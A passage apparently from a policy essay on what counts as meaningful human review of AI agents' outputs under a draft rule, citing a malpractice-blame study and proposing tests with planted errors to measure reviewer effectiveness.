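Sampling and later checks are still worth doing. The draft only prevents a company from describing them as a person's decision. By this definition, Nolla's second and third stages contain no meaningful review, and a system in either stage could operate only under a special agreement with the state.

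An inspector can check most of these from the records. The last one is the most important for agents and the hardest to enforce, because somebody has to decide how many outputs are too many. Nonalgorithmic raises the question of who will do all this reviewing for a whole health system, which the draft leaves unanswered.

Fear of being sued may also encourage better review. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which participants judged a radiologist in a malpractice case. About 75% sided against the radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The study measured blame, not accuracy, but the result gives reviewers a reason to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

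None of these rules requires anyone to measure whether the reviewer catches mistakes. Green proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. A test with planted errors, like the practice list of refunds, would provide that evidence. The rule of three applies to people too, so a reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14% of errors like them. If a reviewer catches three of the 20, the review may still meet every legal requirement, but the company should assume that most of the agent's mistakes will get through and limit what the agent can do.
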